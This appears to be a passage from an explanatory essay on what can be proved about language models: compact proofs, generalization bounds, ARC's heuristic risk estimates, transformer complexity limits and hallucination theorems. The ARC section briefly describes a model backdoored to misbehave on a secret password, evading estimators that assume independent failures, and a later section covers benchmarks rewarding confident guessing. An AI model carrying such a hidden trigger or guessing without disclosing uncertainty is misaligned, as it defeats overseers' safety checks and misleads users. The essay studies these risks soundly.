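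For Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks was the part of the network they could not explain. Each simplification leaves a small error, and a proof must allow for all the errors pushing the answer in the same direction. If there are 10,000 errors of size 0.001, they add up to 10 in the worst case, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are independent. When they simplified several matrices inside the network separately, the guaranteed accuracy became too low to be useful, even though the actual error was small. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

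Their networks also lacked important parts of a real language model, including the layers that usually hold most of its parameters. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits later work on compact proofs to Wu and others in 2024 and Jaburi and others in 2025. It describes the method as useful mainly for grading explanations of networks, because a wrong or vague explanation gives a weak guarantee.

### Guarantees about loss on new text

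Generalization bounds can cover much larger models, because they make a more modest statement. They guarantee that the loss on new text exceeds the loss on the training text by at most a certain gap. One standard version relies on compression:

gap ≤ range × √((bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss on one example, n is the number of independent examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. "Bits" is the length of the shortest description of the model in a code chosen before training. Descriptions of 100 bits can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ models. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one fits the training text by luck.

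In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) smooth the model's predictions because cross-entropy loss otherwise has no upper limit. For example, they can mix in a 10% chance of picking a token at random from the vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens, the range of the loss is then about 13.

The following table applies the formula to a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The term with δ is too small to matter.

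| What counts as an independent example | Bits per parameter | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A document of 1,000 tokens | 2 | 77 |
| A token | 16 | 6.9 |
| A token | 2 | 2.4 |

A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of only 10.8, so a bound of 77 is what theorists call vacuous: it guarantees nothing useful. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. To do so, they had to treat whole documents as the independent examples and compress the models so severely that the models wrote poor text.

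Each token depends on the text before it, so tokens can't be treated as independent. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, account for this dependence with martingales, a tool for random quantities that arrive one after another. They compare the loss on each token with the loss expected given the preceding text. The many tokens then count almost as independent examples would, and much milder compression is enough, such as storing each parameter in fewer bits. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people used in practice. The bounds apply to other tokens that might have followed the same training passages, so they don't directly cover new documents.

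With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives the same limit for every model size, because the description and the training text grow in proportion. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, account for how much the loss varies from token to token and get a limit that shrinks as models grow. The simpler formula in effect assumes the largest possible standard deviation, which is half the range, or 6.5. If the true value is 3, the main term of a limit that uses it falls from 2.4 to 1.1, and if it is 2, the term falls to 0.7.

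Finzi and colleagues found that this variation decreases in larger models. Rounding the parameters to a few bits also damages larger models less, which matters because the bound applies to the rounded model. The researchers offer a theoretical reason for this second trend, which is that as models grow in the Chinchilla proportions, the information they take in grows more slowly than their capacity. The word "provably" in the paper's title applies most directly to the inequality. The paper's forecast of smaller gaps in future models depends on the trends continuing.

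Developers rarely need such bounds to certify a particular model, because they can test it on held-out text. The model is fixed before the test, so the number of candidates doesn't matter, and the same kind of formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the average loss on a million held-out tokens is within about 0.016 of the expected loss on such text. The bounds are more useful for explaining why a model with billions of parameters doesn't merely memorise its training text.

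We cannot forecast capability from a shrinking gap. A model that gives every token equal probability has learned nothing, yet its gap is zero because its loss is the same on all text. To forecast a larger model's loss on new text, we would also need its training loss, which the theorem does not predict. Even with a correct forecast of loss, we would not know what the model can do, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate.

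### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, says its research tries to combine the study of networks' inner workings with formal verification. It wants to keep the step-by-step reasoning of a proof but drop the requirement of certainty, because unexplained errors build up and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push the result in the same direction.

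Suppose a harmful output requires six parts of a network to fail together, and each fails on one input in ten. From these facts alone, a proof can show only that the harmful output occurs on at most one input in ten, since the six parts might always fail on the same inputs. A heuristic estimate, which treats the failures as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, gives one in a million. If someone then shows that two of the parts always fail together, the estimate rises to one in 100,000.

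ARC's post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes judging the explanations behind such estimates by adding how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the behaviour remains once we accept it. If we assume a coin is fair, 20 heads in a row have 20 bits of surprise. The explanation that the coin has two heads might add 10 bits, because such coins are rare, but it makes the result unsurprising. The total falls to 10 bits, so the explanation is worth having.

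The method's estimate can be badly wrong if it overlooks a dependence between parts of the network. If someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret password, its parts are designed to fail together, and an estimate that assumes they are independent will miss the danger. ARC's researchers want an estimator whose errors can't be predicted from what it already takes into account, but their first attempt to define this formally had serious drawbacks.

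According to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, ARC has had a more concrete goal since 2025, which is to estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs more efficiently than by testing random inputs. If one output in a billion is catastrophic, a billion random tests will find one on average. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also deals with rare unsafe outputs, but it criticises estimates that have no guarantee of accuracy and looks for proven limits instead.

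### Why software is easier

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make proofs about ordinary software much cheaper, so that programmers can verify much more of it. A language model can write such proofs despite its mistakes, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. But the property to be proved must be defined exactly. For example, a programmer can try to prove that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever its input, because the rules of the programming language define memory errors precisely. No comparable definition exists for being good at research or giving sound advice.

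Programmers also write code in separate pieces, each with a purpose that a proof can use, whereas training produces parameters without any such plan. More labour alone would not remove this problem. Two researchers used Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition. It settled almost as many properties as the winner but faced the same limits on network size and on what people can specify.

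### From one network to the next

Even a perfect proof about one network doesn't apply to a larger one. Part of each proof by Gross and colleagues holds for every network of the same design, but they calculate the guaranteed minimum accuracy from one network's parameters. They had to repeat this calculation for each of their 151 networks, and for another network the guaranteed minimum could be zero.

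Some verifiers, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, can account for small changes to a network's parameters. Verifiers can also compare networks, since the competition's new format lets a property refer to more than one network. Researchers could in principle prove that a large model gives the same answers as a small one on some set of inputs, but only after training both. To prove anything about the larger model's abilities before training it, they would need a theorem that covers how training sets its parameters, and nobody has one whose assumptions hold for a large language model.

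## Proofs that some capability is out of reach

Nobody can yet prove what a larger language model will be able to do, but some researchers argue they can prove that certain tasks will always be out of reach. Such impossibility theorems can cover networks that nobody has trained yet, but each applies only to the problem in its formal statement, which may be much harder than the task people have in mind.

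### Learning human behaviour from data

In the broadest claim, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" (*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*).

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method, and a suitable program certainly exists. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from a distribution 𝒟, she has to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

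Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described by n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it must not shrink faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition. If every situation is a yes-or-no question with one human answer, a program that gets 51% right is good enough.

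The "Ingenia Theorem" holds that no method can solve this problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast learning method M solves the problem.
2. Take any distribution of n-bit strings labelled 0 or 1 for which one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
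3. Run M on samples from this distribution and test the resulting program on new samples. If it beats guessing, the perfect program exists. If M keeps failing, it almost certainly doesn't.
4. M would therefore distinguish the two cases quickly. But a theorem from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, implies that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of problems that seem to have none.

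Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that does not capture human behaviour even approximately.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the meaning of 𝒟 changes during the argument. Dr. Ingenia's 𝒟 describes human behaviour, but the second step allows any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn from human behaviour but fail on these artificial distributions, in which case the third step would fail. If M has to work on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, a result similar to the no-free-lunch theorems.

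The proof does not depend on 𝒟 coming from people. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that computers cannot learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is an easy task.

He also argues that a repaired proof would have to consider inductive biases, which make a learning system better at finding some patterns than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs. He grants that leaving these biases out is not a flaw in the existing proof, which covers all learning methods. The biases matter once 𝒟 is a particular distribution, because some system may be well suited to it.

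His main objection is correct and defeats the argument. The theorem's standard is also so low that very simple programs can meet it on some data. For example, if people answer yes to 60% of questions, a program that always answers yes beats chance by ten percentage points.

A defender of the theorem could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard distributions. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave them out, some cases are impossible to learn but uninteresting, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. Such cases would also have to be very common to matter, because the theorem's standard is an average over situations. These arguments do not prove that a machine can learn human behaviour efficiently, and Guerzhoy does not claim they do.

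### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other theorems concern what transformers can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that reads n tokens and answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming the numbers inside it have at most about log n bits each. Problems in TC⁰ can be solved by a simple circuit in which each part counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. The circuit can get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper.

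A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, which makes it fast to train, but it can perform only a fixed number of consecutive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this may be an inherent weakness of scaling, since any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

Following a ball hidden under one of five cups shows the difficulty. The ball starts under cup 1, and the input is a list of swaps:

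| Cups swapped | Ball is now under |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Cup 3 |
| 2 and 5 | Cup 3 |
| 3 and 4 | Cup 4 |
| 1 and 4 | Cup 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Cup 2 |

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only the previous position and the next swap to find the new one, while a model that answers immediately has to work out the effect of the whole list within its fixed number of layers. If a standard conjecture holds, this problem is outside TC⁰, so no single transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

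The limit may have no effect on lists of realistic length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs, so a million swaps take only 20 rounds. If each round takes two layers, an 80-layer network could in principle follow about a trillion swaps, and every two extra layers would double that number. The theorem does not rule out parameters that do this, though training might not produce them.

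In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps before it answers:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Perhaps slightly more, but no known example benefits |
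| Proportional to n | The cup problem and all similar tracking tasks |
| Proportional to n² | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

With suitable parameters and unlimited steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Merrill and Sabharwal, whose proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, warn that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result for numbers with a fixed count of bits, which is closer to real hardware.

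### Whether agents face a similar limit

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that AI agents cannot carry out or check tasks above a certain complexity. They estimate that a model processes a prompt of N tokens in about N² × d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. A small Llama model, for example, used about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, regardless of its content.

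They conclude that when a prompt contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Their proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in much less.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the model's total computation is fixed. A model can write more steps when a task is longer, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that enough steps let it solve problems that take n³ or even n¹⁰ operations. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each step still does the same limited amount of computation. But a processor also does a limited amount of computation in each cycle, and it can solve large problems by running for many cycles.

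Sikka and Sikka also object, correctly, that models can't write enough steps in practice. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, far too many to write out. An agent can instead write a short program and run it. They accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than one model alone.

The time-hierarchy theorem also doesn't show that any particular task is hard. Sikka and Sikka give the example of checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Without shortcuts, this would require comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A method known since 1962 reuses the best partial routes and needs only about 400 million steps, less than a hundredth of the operations the Llama model used for 17 tokens.

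Finally, Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, so their theorem, even if it held, would not show that the answer is wrong. A model could also reply that the task is too long for it, which would fail to solve the task but would not be false.

### Why base models state falsehoods

A stronger result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assume that the n training documents are independent and contain only true statements, with at most one such fact in each. They also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. With a probability of at least 99%, the following then holds:

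hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. A calibrated model assigns each statement a probability that matches how often it occurs in real text.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. We can estimate, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about 20% of further statements would be facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones, and nearly all are false because only one date is right for each person, so about a fifth of what it states will be false. The example illustrates the idea behind the formula, but the formula itself guarantees nothing about birthdays, however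 large the sample. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the term with 300 in it is about 0.82, which is more than M. The formula is informative only when falsehoods outnumber facts far more heavily, as with statements about who ate what for lunch, where and when.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in this framework, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text comes from. If that body is Wikipedia, a model counts as hallucinating whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct proof of a new theorem.

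Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their formula also gives a useful bound for birthdays. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 7.7% when trained on a million examples, and at least 18.9% when trained on a billion. They also prove that some calibrated learner has an error rate of at most about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

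The theorem covers models of any size, so adding parameters does not help. Pretraining also tends to make a model calibrated in the theorem's sense, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all its likelier answers together. More data helps if it repeats facts that had appeared only once, but it also adds new facts. Kalai and Vempala note that when the frequencies of facts follow a power law, the share of facts that appear once often stays constant as a dataset grows. They find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly or follow from rules, as in arithmetic.

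A model can avoid these falsehoods by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated, because it gives that reply far more often than the reply appears in its training text. They therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to decline, although it still can't reliably give the missing birthdays unless it can look them up.

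Most benchmarks discourage models from declining to answer. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 60% confident in an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 points and declining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence level, such as 90%, and subtracting nine points for each wrong answer at that level. The same guess would then have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, so the model should decline. At 95% confidence, answering would have an expected score of 0.5.

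### Worst cases and the cases that occur

A worst-case theorem shows that every method fails in at least one case, which is usually little evidence of how often a method fails in practice. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, note that the standard theory of learning is worst-case in two ways, since a learner must cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. A developer needs a model to cope only with the functions and distributions that people care about.

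Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia Theorem to claiming that a particular logic puzzle is hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general. In the satisfiability problem, a solver must make every condition on a list true, and each condition offers several alternatives. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, but a fast method exists for those in which no condition offers more than two alternatives. Verifying neural networks is also hard in the worst case, yet verifiers often succeed on particular networks.

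*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) presents false answers as an innate limitation of language models, but its theorem does not cover errors on problems within their computational abilities. The limitation is also compatible with excellent performance, since it would apply even to a model that errs on one question in a trillion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this contrast in its title. Kalai and Vempala's result is more useful for prediction because it gives a rate, although only for calibrated models and arbitrary facts.

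The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are individual cases, so they do not refute any of these theorems. By July, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. There might still be no fast method for every problem of this kind. But the case counts against Sikka and Sikka's broader conclusion that verifying a task is often harder than doing it.

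In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table by adding up many products. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has 20! of these products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The proofs show that as the table grows, any formula or sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the permanent must grow in length faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

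Merrill and Sabharwal had listed computing the permanent among the problems that, under a standard conjecture, a transformer cannot solve exactly in one pass on large inputs. An AI system can prove a theorem about permanents without calculating a large one, just as a person can prove that there are infinitely many primes without listing them. The system can also make some false statements along the way, because a proof checker can catch invalid steps. Both companies' proofs come with versions for Lean, one such checker.
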